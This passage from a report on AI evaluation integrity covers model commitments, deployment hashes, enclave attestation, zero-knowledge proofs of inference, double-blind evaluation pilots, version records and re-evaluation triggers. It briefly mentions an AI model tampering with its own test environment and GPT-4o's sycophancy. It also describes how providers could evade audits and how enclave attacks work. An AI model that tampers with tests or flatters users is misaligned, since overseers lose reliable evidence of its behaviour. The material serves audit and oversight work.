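A provider can also hide a substitution in simpler ways, by serving a compressed copy of the model or by using one for only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four open models from those of compressed copies. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues also tried Model Equality Testing on a mixture in which 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy, and the test flagged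 it about as often as it would have flagged an unchanged model.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that developers have a motive to swap versions, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars recognized an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer usually knows when evaluators are testing and controls the system throughout, so it would not need to detect the test. The paper does not name a developer that has swapped versions.

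Stronger evidence has to concern the weights and software themselves. It usually starts with a commitment, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains using an insurance company that passes an audit of its private model. The company publishes

com = Commit(m; ρ)

where m is the model and ρ is a random string. The commitment is *hiding*, so it reveals nothing about the model, and *binding*, so the company can't feasibly present a different model later as the one it committed to. The order of events matters. In the workflow that the paper illustrates, the company sees the audit data before it commits, which would let it fit a model to the audit. An evaluator should therefore get the commitment before revealing any questions.

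A company could still commit to one model and serve another, so something must also link the answers to the commitment.

### A hash of the deployed package

Replicate labels each deployment with a hash. An evaluator can record the hash while testing and later request it instead of a model name. Abraham and Bucknall say the evaluator can then verify that the served package is bit-identical to the tested one. They found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they examined.

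That is true only if the host is honest. Someone with a copy of the package can recompute its hash, but can't see which package produced a particular answer, so they still have to trust Replicate to match the hash to the answer.

A hash covers whatever is in the package, typically the weights and the code that runs them. It leaves out filters on other servers, the hardware, and any files that the code downloads when it starts. A new hash also doesn't show whether a change is important, since saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash too. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte of weights takes only about 17 minutes, and the host needs to do it just once per version.

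### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter what is inside. It can also provide attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process, which has five steps:

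1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the signing key derived from them.
2. At start-up, each layer of software hashes the next before passing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the model. That program can then hash the weights and settings as it loads them.
3. The enclave generates a new pair of encryption keys and includes the public one in a report with the hashes. The chip signs the report.
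4. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares every hash with the expected value. The report must also contain a random number that the evaluator has just sent, which shows that it isn't an old report.
5. The evaluator encrypts requests with the public key from the report, so that only the measured enclave can read them.

The expected values come from reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. Without reproducible builds, an evaluator can tell that the software has not changed but not what it does.

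The evaluator must now trust the chip manufacturers instead of the provider's description of its system. Intel or AMD signs the report and supplies closed firmware that outsiders can't rebuild, and NVIDIA does the same for the graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the model's calculations.

Attestation detects any change to a measured component between one start-up and another, but not necessarily changes made after start-up. For example, Trask and colleagues describe measured software that lets an administrator log in and alter the code once the enclave has issued its report. They also speculate that an enclave would halt at once if an AI model tampered with its own test environment, but this would require software that keeps measuring while the model runs.

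The loss of speed depends heavily on the set-up. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one NVIDIA H100, and its output per second fell by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses on the newer B200 of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in the lower figure. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports losses of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300 with the same serving software. The delay came from the encrypted connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer, while the GPU's own arithmetic hardly slowed down. The connection matters more as GPUs get faster.

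### A proof for each answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. A provider can use one to show that it has weights matching a published commitment and that running them on a given prompt produces a given answer. The provider commits to the weights, runs the model, expresses the whole calculation as equations, and generates a short proof that the equations hold. The evaluator then checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

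The evaluator needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not the provider or a chip manufacturer. Checking the proof reveals any substitution of the weights, even for a single request. But the proof doesn't cover answers that come without proofs, or system prompts and filters left out of the statement being proved. Because the inference software draws tokens at random, the statement must also cover the draw, or the provider could pick whichever plausible token it preferred.

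Proofs take much longer to produce than to check. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the zkLLM system takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and the evaluator can check the 183-kilobyte proof in 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* cites a general-purpose system that needs about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token on the same model. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. That estimate may be too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas a model can process a finished answer in one pass. Even so, these proofs take too long to produce for any provider to attach them to ordinary traffic.

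Researchers have therefore tried checking only a sample. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a chosen path through the network. The evaluator needs about 12 milliseconds to check them. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes. It also provides less certainty than a full proof, and less secrecy because it reveals some of the weights.

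*IMMACULATE* (2026) instead checks randomly chosen requests. If a provider cheats on a fraction q of requests, the chance that k checks catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^k

The paper assumes that a cheating provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. At that rate, 44 checks give a 99% chance of catching it. If the provider cheats on only 0.1% of requests, the same confidence takes about 4,600 checks. The paper also assumes that providers cheat to save or make money, and leaves out substitutions that raise the cost of computation. A developer that swaps models to pass a safety audit might not care about that cost.

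*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system intended for commercial APIs, but its GPU experiments used a 16-gigabyte consumer card and an 84-gigabyte workstation card. The largest commercial models need far more memory than either card has.

### Hiding the weights and the questions

Enclaves can also solve what Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call the mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M the information it requires from the evaluator, with P_E and R_E defined the same way for the evaluator. The problem exists when

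P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

that is, when each side needs something the other wants to hide. The exact model version can be in both P_M and R_E, because evaluators need to know it and a detailed description might reveal trade secrets. An arbitrary identifier for each version would avoid this, and so would a commitment.

Evaluators may also want to keep their test questions from the developer, but the query logs that help a developer notice misuse also reveal the questions. ARC Prize, for example, tested o3 only on its "semi-private" puzzles and kept the fully private set away from OpenAI's servers.

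An enclave allows an evaluation to run without the developer revealing its weights to the evaluator or the evaluator revealing its questions to the developer. Both sides inspect the software and check the attestation report, and the developer sends its weights and the evaluator its questions in encrypted form. The enclave runs only code that both have approved, releases only the agreed results, and then shuts down and erases everything.

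The code may be secret, which makes approval harder. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of the listed functions can send data out, so the other side can approve code it hasn't fully read.

Secrecy about methods can also limit what evaluators find. After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more problems if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can instead give evaluators more information about the model, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort.

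### The pilots so far

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tested the idea with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used public stand-ins for the secret material: the small 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on and running the evaluation took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer the files, compute and return the results. The evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights.

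*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on Amazon enclaves without a GPU, which required compressing the weights to four bits each. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of this 48-fold difference in cost came from the missing GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled it. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the GPU version 58.9%.

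On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first pilot in which both sides had genuine secrets. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a light model from 2025, although *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the model as "frontier class". Google hasn't published the model's size, but it ran uncompressed on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so at two bytes per weight it presumably has fewer than 40 billion weights.

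AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran one evaluation using unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other using its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The technical report gives no scores, so the evaluations show only that the procedure worked.

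It worked, with some exceptions that Trask and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 report. Google's software contained proprietary code that the evaluators could neither inspect nor check against an approved list, but AVERI agreed to go ahead. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, because the builds include private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators still had to trust the company whose model they were testing. And the 2026 report describes no step that compared the tested weights with those behind Google's public API. The pilot is therefore better evidence that enclaves can protect secrets than that they can prove which version the public is using.

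### An audit checked six months later

*Attestable Audits* proposes a way to prove that a public service is running the audited model. An enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data to the score. The public service also runs in enclaves, which load a model only if its hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its audit score.

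Suppose an auditor uses a version of this design to test a chatbot in January, shortly before its release. The published record has separate entries for the weights, the safety filter and the serving software. In July, the auditor opens an ordinary customer account, requests a new attestation report and compares its entries with the published ones. The account has to be an ordinary one because the developer could keep one unchanged server for auditors and send everyone else to another.

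What the auditor learns depends on which components the January record covers:

| Change since January | Record covers only the weights | Record has separate entries | Record is one hash of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Mismatch | Weights differ | Mismatch, cause unknown |
| New filter | Match | Filter differs | Mismatch, cause unknown |
| Software upgrade | Match | Software differs | Mismatch, cause unknown |

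If the developer has fine-tuned the weights, all three kinds of record reveal it, even if the new model gives the same answers as the old one to every question the auditor has asked. The hash can't show how much the behaviour has changed, so the auditor has to repeat the audit, or at least the most important tests.

A record that covers only the weights gives false reassurance about the filter, because the weights can still match even if the chatbot now answers questions that it refused in January. The same problem arises if the record lists the filter but the developer moves filtering to a server outside the enclave, unless the measured software sends every answer through the listed filter.

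The list of approved hashes has to include the software, because unlisted software could load the approved weights, hash them correctly and then add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Every routine upgrade then causes a mismatch, even if it only repairs a security hole. If the weights, filter and software have separate entries, the auditor can see that the weights and filter are unchanged, have someone rebuild the new software from its source code, rerun a control set and add the new hash to the list.

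If the software is proprietary, as in Google's pilot, the auditor can't rebuild it. An unchanged hash still shows that the software is the same as in January, which is most of what this auditor needs. The remaining risk is code that downloads new instructions or behaves differently after a certain date.

A design like this can also cover a model that has been changed in a known way. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original. They suggest that a developer could then audit the compressed version and deploy the original. The statement doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and the MMLU scores they report are a reason to test both.

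### Scale, broken chips and unwilling providers

Every pilot so far has used a model small enough for one machine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said in January that such methods had to become significantly more efficient before they could work for frontier models. Encrypting the traffic between the many GPUs that share a large model is likely to be the harder part, since the slowdown on a single GPU can be only a few percent. Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

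Hardware flaws are a more basic problem, because anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge its reports. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. SecurityWeek reports that the device costs under $1,000 to build and that the attack defeats the latest Intel and AMD enclaves as well as NVIDIA's GPU attestation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system.

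Designers of enclave systems often exclude such attacks, as *PAL\*M* (2026) does, because an outsider would have to get into the data centre. That is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers, but an evaluator checking a provider has less reason to accept it, since the provider may own the data centre. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone, without physical access, can extract the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first chips with SEV-SNP, the company's current enclave technology.

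Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a forged result harder to pass off as genuine, but it exposes the weights and questions to more hardware, and one compromised enclave is enough to leak them.

Frequent updates could overwhelm the auditor. If each backend code returned by OpenAI's gpt-4.1 in spring 2026 had represented a separately measured configuration, someone would have had to approve nearly four a day. A practical list of approved configurations would group identical servers and accept any software version that an agreed reviewer had cleared.

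All of these mechanisms need the provider's cooperation, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer can refuse if it dislikes an evaluator's terms. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend attestation mainly for regulators, who can give companies a reason to cooperate, and behavioural tests for ordinary research. But with almost no effort, a developer could publish a commitment to its weights and configuration with every release. A later inspector could check the model against that commitment, as with the hash in the model version clause.

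## Reporting the version and deciding when to evaluate again

Readers of a published evaluation rarely have a commitment or an attestation report to check, so they have to judge from the evaluators' report whether the result applies to the system they use. Evaluators can help by publishing a version record, which lists everything that identifies the tested system, along with the evidence that it stayed the same during the study.

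### A version record for one study

Suppose that a university group tests whether an invented model, example-1, refuses to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. The group sends 400 requests five times each through the developer's public API, and the model refuses 97% of the time. The version record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
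| Claim | The snapshot refuses at least 95% of these requests | Raw outputs |
| Identifier | Requested example-1-2026-12-14; every response returned the same name | Saved responses; the provider's word for the weights behind the name |
| Host | The developer's own API, version 2026-11-01, standard service tier, British account | Saved requests and responses |
| Dates | First request 11 January 2027, 09:02 UTC; last request 5 February 2027, 16:40 UTC | The group's word; the provider's logs could confirm it |
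| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, at most 4,000 tokens, temperature not adjustable | Saved requests; the provider's word that it applied them |
| System prompt and tools | None sent; any hidden prompt unknown | Saved requests; the provider's word for the rest |
| Filters | Provider's default, version unknown; 31 answers blocked and counted separately from refusals | Visible blocks; the provider's word for the rest |
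| Scoring | Code at commit 4f9c2e1; answers graded by grader-2-2026-10-05 | Anyone can run the code |
| Raw outputs | All 2,000 answers with their requests; hash published on 6 February | Anyone can recompute the scores |
| Checks for change | 300 control questions, run three times beforehand and four times during the study; no alarm | Anyone can repeat them until the snapshot retires |
| Availability | No retirement before 14 December 2027 | The provider's policy |

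A reader with these files can recompute the 97%, look for badly scored answers and send the same requests again while the snapshot is available. Without the provider's logs, the reader has to trust the group about the dates and about whether it left out any runs. Everyone outside the provider has to rely on it for information about the weights, hidden prompts, filter version, numerical precision and hardware. The group should write "unknown" in these fields, because a missing field could also mean that nobody asked.

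Evaluators easily overlook the grader. If a hosted model scores the answers, its version can change too, and a grader that became stricter in the third week would look like a change in example-1. If the group pins the grader's version and saves the raw answers, it can rescore them all with the same version.

"No alarm" also means little unless the record gives the size of change that the check could have missed. The group ran four checks, so it divided the usual 5% significance threshold by four. If accuracy on the control set is near 80%, an unpaired comparison of 300 new answers with 900 baseline answers has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 9 percentage points, but would probably miss a fall of 4 points.

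Two mistakes in Sarkar's self-audit show why evaluators should save outputs from the first day and publish their code. Sarkar began saving raw outputs partway through the study, so there are none for two of the 22 prompts, and the analysis of how answers varied left out one of the eight ranked models. Sarkar's documentation also described a tolerance as relative to the average, whereas the code used an absolute value. Under one definition 80 of 98 cases had stabilised, and under the other 50 had. Readers could not have found this mismatch from the documentation alone. Sarkar recommends publishing a measurement date and noting which round of measurements produced each figure, which also makes it possible to separate results if a model changes between rounds.

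### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and outsiders can do the grading. For example, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports with STREAM, all from the spring before the standard came out.

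One STREAM criterion requires developers to state which versions they tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had its full safeguards. If they tested only other versions, they must also estimate the difference in capability from the released model to get full credit. Other criteria cover safeguards, prompts, tools, sampling settings and limits on computation. Developers can leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent body that publicly vouches for them. This arrangement would also suit the record of an unreleased model.

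In McCaslin and colleagues' example answer, each version has a timestamp accurate to the second. The timestamp identifies the version inside the company, but an outsider can't put it in an API request. The 28 criteria don't include the host, the dates of testing or checks for change. A third-party evaluator needs these details, though a developer testing on its own computers can mostly do without them.

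*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 results that others have published for 5,816 models and flags missing information. For ordinary tests, its reproducibility check covers only two settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, it also covers the software that ran the agent, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Even so, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of these fields. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and developers none.

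Some of the missing settings may be in papers or system cards that the collection's software didn't capture, so these figures describe only what a reader can find in structured records. The check is also becoming outdated, because some models no longer accept a custom temperature. Evaluators of those models should report this and give the reasoning effort instead.

*Evaluation Cards* has a more serious weakness as a version record. To connect results from different sources, Reuel and colleagues treat "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as names for one model. But gpt-4-0613 is a snapshot, and the alias gpt-4 has not always pointed to it. The March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 gave nearly opposite answers about prime numbers, so merging the names could combine results from snapshots that behave differently. In 94 of 181 cases where several organizations reported the same metric, their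 scores differed by more than 5%. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but without exact snapshots nobody can rule out that the organizations tested different versions.

A third-party evaluator can use STREAM to report the safeguards and test methods, and add the host, the dates, the returned identifier and the checks for change.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Evaluators can record only what providers disclose. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures that disclosure. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider does not publicly disclose with a named version and date.

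The scorecard has 29 questions for nine companies that serve their own models, covering version names, changelogs, chatbots, retirement, safety evaluations, repeatability and outside monitoring. It has four separate questions for seven hosting services. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a quoted passage. Archived pages from up to a year earlier filled some gaps, and the final evidence had more than 270 entries. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, without scoring the companies again. This audit should have caught unsupported scores, but it doesn't show whether a second person would have independently reached the same ones.

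| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags changes relevant to safety in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, partly |
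| Lets outsiders trace an API response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The fourth row is uncertain because the paper gives "four of nine" in words and 3/9 in its code for the same question. None of its tables lists the changelog scores by company, so they can't show which figure is right. The paper also describes Cohere as the highest scorer, although OpenAI has 23 points to Cohere's 22. Cohere leads only by percentage, 62.9% to 62.2%, because it has no comparable chatbot and two questions didn't apply to it. One judgment by the scorer could reverse that order.

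The hosts' scores are harder to reconcile with the text. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four. Only Together AI got the point for disclosing numerical precision, so the other five must have earned the remaining three points, including the one for "immutable deployment identifiers or content-hashed deployments". Yet the paper presents Replicate's hashed deployments as unique. The scorer may have accepted weaker identifiers from the other hosts, so a score of three may not mean that a host's deployments are fixed.

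Anthropic is the one company that partly names the evaluated snapshot. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's API name refers to one fixed version. The credit is partial because some dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. The table of scores still counts this as a full point.

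The zero for tracing responses is more convincing if one reads the question strictly. The definition requires that an outsider can use public information to map an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. A customer who receives an answer from Claude Opus 4.7 can arguably do this already, at least for the figures that come from the final snapshot. But in their discussion, Abraham and Bucknall also ask for a way to verify that the served weights, system prompt and filters match the evaluated ones. No company offers that, so the zero is sound as a finding that outsiders can't verify the match, but less convincing as a finding that nobody connects model names to evaluations.

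The scorecard's most useful result is that seven companies published safety figures, but only one named, even partly, the snapshot that produced them. Naming a snapshot takes one sentence, so the cost of testing can't explain why the others didn't.

### Where the chain breaks for GPT-5

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as an example because OpenAI documented it unusually well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* gives safety results for models labeled gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but API customers request gpt-5-2025-08-07 and get that name back. The card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the results, so readers can't link them to the served model even if they accept OpenAI's documentation without proof.

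The snapshot is probably the released form of gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI writes that the API gives direct access to the thinking model, and the date in the snapshot's name is the day GPT-5 launched. But the card's results could come from a slightly earlier checkpoint, and once OpenAI retires GPT-5, customers will no longer be able to compare its behaviour with the card.

Results for a fixed model are even harder to apply to ChatGPT, where a router chose between the fast model and the thinking model for each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models, and smaller versions took over once a user reached the usage limit. If one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and the other refuses 90%, ChatGPT refuses 96.4% when the router sends 80% of such requests to the first model. If further training makes the router split them evenly, the rate falls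 to 94%, although neither model has changed.

Abraham and Bucknall add that OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so an outsider can't tell which revision of the policies applied to the evaluated version. This matters less than the missing snapshot name, because the system card reports how the models behaved, while the policies set rules for customers. The policy revision is useful mainly for judging whether a refusal followed the rules of the time.

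### Terms that restrict benchmarking

The contract may forbid an evaluator to test the model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine companies have terms that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere bars use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services for competing products, and a company could interpret that restriction broadly enough to cover a comparison with a rival's model. Among the hosts, Together AI discloses the most about numerical precision, but its terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking" and so forbid customers to measure the effect of that precision.

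The scorecard gives no point for either kind of clause, but they pose different risks. Cohere's wording plainly covers an academic benchmark. A clause about competing products probably doesn't apply to a university that sells nothing, though the university's lawyers may hesitate. In the known case of enforcement, Anthropic used such a clause in July 2025 to withdraw access to Claude from OpenAI, a direct competitor. Press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that companies do use these clauses, but it is weak evidence that they would use them against a nonprofit.

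Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour to protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, an evaluator might have to disclose its methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. A provider notified before the test could identify the evaluator's account and treat its requests differently, so notice after the last measurement would be safer. A strict ban on commercial purposes could also exclude security companies that do some of the most demanding evaluations for a fee. A better condition might be that the evaluator doesn't use the answers to build a competing model, which is what the clauses are meant to prevent.

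Until such protection exists, evaluators should save a dated copy of the terms with the version record and ask for written permission if the wording is as broad as Cohere's.

### When a change calls for a new evaluation

Testing everything again after every change would be wasteful, and waiting for a new model name would miss changes to filters and prompts. Abraham and Bucknall argue that laws and codes rely on phrases such as "material change" without defining how much behaviour has to change. They propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty for the provider:

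- A capability trigger applies if benchmark scores move beyond a set threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or a dangerous capability appears for the first time. The provider must then carry out a full re-evaluation.
- A drift trigger applies if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set threshold, for example in their general content or in how reliably they follow a required format. The provider must update its documentation.
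- A component trigger applies if the provider changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the router, the tools or the amount of computation per answer. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

They do not specify which behaviours should count or how to set the thresholds. Random variation limits how low a threshold can be. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests of a certain kind, and a provider tests it twice, unchanged, on independent sets of 400 such requests. The two measured refusal rates will differ by 3 percentage points or more about 16% of the time. With sets of 2,000 requests, this happens about 0.2% of the time. A 3-point threshold is therefore reasonable with 2,000 requests but would cause frequent false alarms with 400.

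Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that fixed thresholds give providers an incentive to optimize for them, by keeping answers to known prompts steady while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving secret tests to trusted outsiders, but accept that these measures won't entirely prevent such optimization.

A provider can also stay under a threshold by accident. If it compares each version with the one before, five updates that each lower refusals by 2 points never cross a 3-point threshold, though the total drop is 10 points. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version would reveal the decline at the second update. The tests may also omit the behaviour that changes. OpenAI's tests omitted sycophancy in GPT-4o, so a capability trigger based on them would not have stopped the launch.

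The EU's Code of Practice uses a broader test. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the Code to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks of an advanced model are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think something has "materially undermined" that justification. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a new use of the model and a serious incident. Companies that make such a change deliberately must finish the update and a full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

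A company must update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is similarly safe to one the company has already assessed. The company must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of its approval. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 business days, provided it sends an interim report straight away.

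The European Commission also counts better test methods as grounds for an update. Even an unchanged version can therefore need a new evaluation, for instance if researchers find a more effective way to bring out a dangerous capability.

The Code is less useful to outsiders. Each updated report must include a changelog with a version number and date, but these refer to the report, and one report can cover many versions of a model. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code's threshold also concerns severe risks to society, and a change far below it can overturn a narrower finding. The phishing study measured 97% and claims at least 95%, so a fall of just over 2 percentage points would make its claim false without necessarily being a concern for the AI Office.

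Third-party evaluators should base the threshold for evaluating again on their own claim. When they learn of a change, they can rerun the tests that the claim depends on, and repeat the full evaluation if the result is close to the limit.

### New weights, a new filter and a new system prompt

Suppose that the developer of example-1 makes one of three changes after the phishing study ends:

| Change | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | EU Code | The phishing study |
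|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Capability or drift trigger, if the change crosses a threshold | Full assessment before release, if the change undermines the case for acceptable risk | Run the whole study again |
| New filter | Component trigger; also a capability trigger if refusals change enough | The same, and more likely if the filter is weaker | Repeat all 400 requests and add harmless ones |
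| New system prompt | Component trigger; also the others if behaviour changes enough | The same; the report must include the prompt | Repeat the requests only if the prompt affects the API |

New weights can change any behaviour, so the group should treat the result as a new study even if the developer describes the update as minor. Abraham and Bucknall's list of components doesn't include the weights, so if a fine-tuned model crosses neither of the other thresholds, their system may not require the company to disclose the change. Any change of weights should go in the public log, whatever the tests show. A drift trigger might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, because its general style had changed, but OpenAI would only have had to update its documentation.

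A new filter doesn't change the model's capabilities, so a result obtained with the filters off remains valid. The phishing result was obtained with the filters on, so a new filter can raise or lower it. The group should also send harmless requests that resemble phishing, such as one for a genuine password reminder from a bank, because otherwise a filter that blocks every email about passwords would look like an improvement.

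If a developer adds a new system prompt only to the chatbot, the API result stays the same but becomes a poorer guide to what chatbot users will see. A component trigger would have required Anthropic to promptly disclose its instruction to keep replies short in Claude Code. Whether that change would also have required a re-evaluation depends on the threshold and on whether the test set included the affected tasks.

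Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist such rules, which raise costs and expose them to audits, but reply that aviation, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for changes. A log of components seems the easiest part for companies to accept, because a company that manages its software properly already keeps one.

### Judging a published evaluation

A reader can learn most of what matters by asking five questions:

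1. Does the report name one snapshot and the service that hosted it?
2. Does it give the dates of the first and last requests?
3. Does every main result come from that snapshot?
4. Did the evaluators check for changes, and do they state how large a change they could have missed?
5. Can someone else get the raw outputs or query the same version?

If the report names only a family, such as "GPT-5", the reader can't tell which version the results describe. A snapshot name and the dates identify the version, but the reader still has only the provider's promise that it stayed the same. Checks for change add independent evidence of whether it did. If the report includes raw outputs, others can find scoring mistakes even after the version is no longer available.

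Readers can't answer these questions from a conference badge. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, reviewed 640 papers and found that badges often show that a study's materials exist, but don't consistently guarantee that the materials run as described or will stay reproducible.

The GPT-5 system card fails the first question. The Claude Opus 4.7 card passes it if readers set aside the figures that are maximums over several snapshots. The phishing study does well on all five questions, but its weekly check could have missed a change several times larger than the 2-point margin its claim depends on. Before relying on the 97%, a careful reader would use the saved outputs to check whether the refusal rate was the same in January and February.

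## Keeping a version available after the study

The saved outputs of the phishing study can last for decades, but another team can send new requests to example-1 only until its developer retires the model. For many published studies, that leaves little time. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of widely used language models from the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model's retirement date fell before the paper appeared or within two years afterwards. The share is probably higher now, because the study treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date and OpenAI has since announced one. Counting all 1,318 mentions of GPT-4o would raise the figure to 56%, although some of those papers came out more than two years before the retirement date.

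OpenAI set a single date, 23 October 2026, for shutting down GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1, which together account for about 3,900 of the mentions. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that programmers can keep an old software library for as long as they like, but every request to a hosted model fails once the provider shuts it down. Only the developer can then bring the model back, and only if it has kept the parts needed to run it.

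### Stored weights and a working service

The weights are the part of a retired system that nobody can rebuild, because retraining the model would be expensive and would produce different weights. To reproduce the system as it was during the study, the developer also needs the tokenizer, the software that runs the model, chips that the software supports, and the prompts, filters and settings used at the time.

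Even a small project has a lot to store. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes adapting a speech recognition model to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. Each saved model file contains the weights, configuration and tokenizer, which is enough to restore the model in a compatible version of the NeMo software. The developers also record the prompt, the decoding mode, the program that starts the model and a checksum for detecting changes to the file. These records help them repeat an evaluation as well as restore the model.

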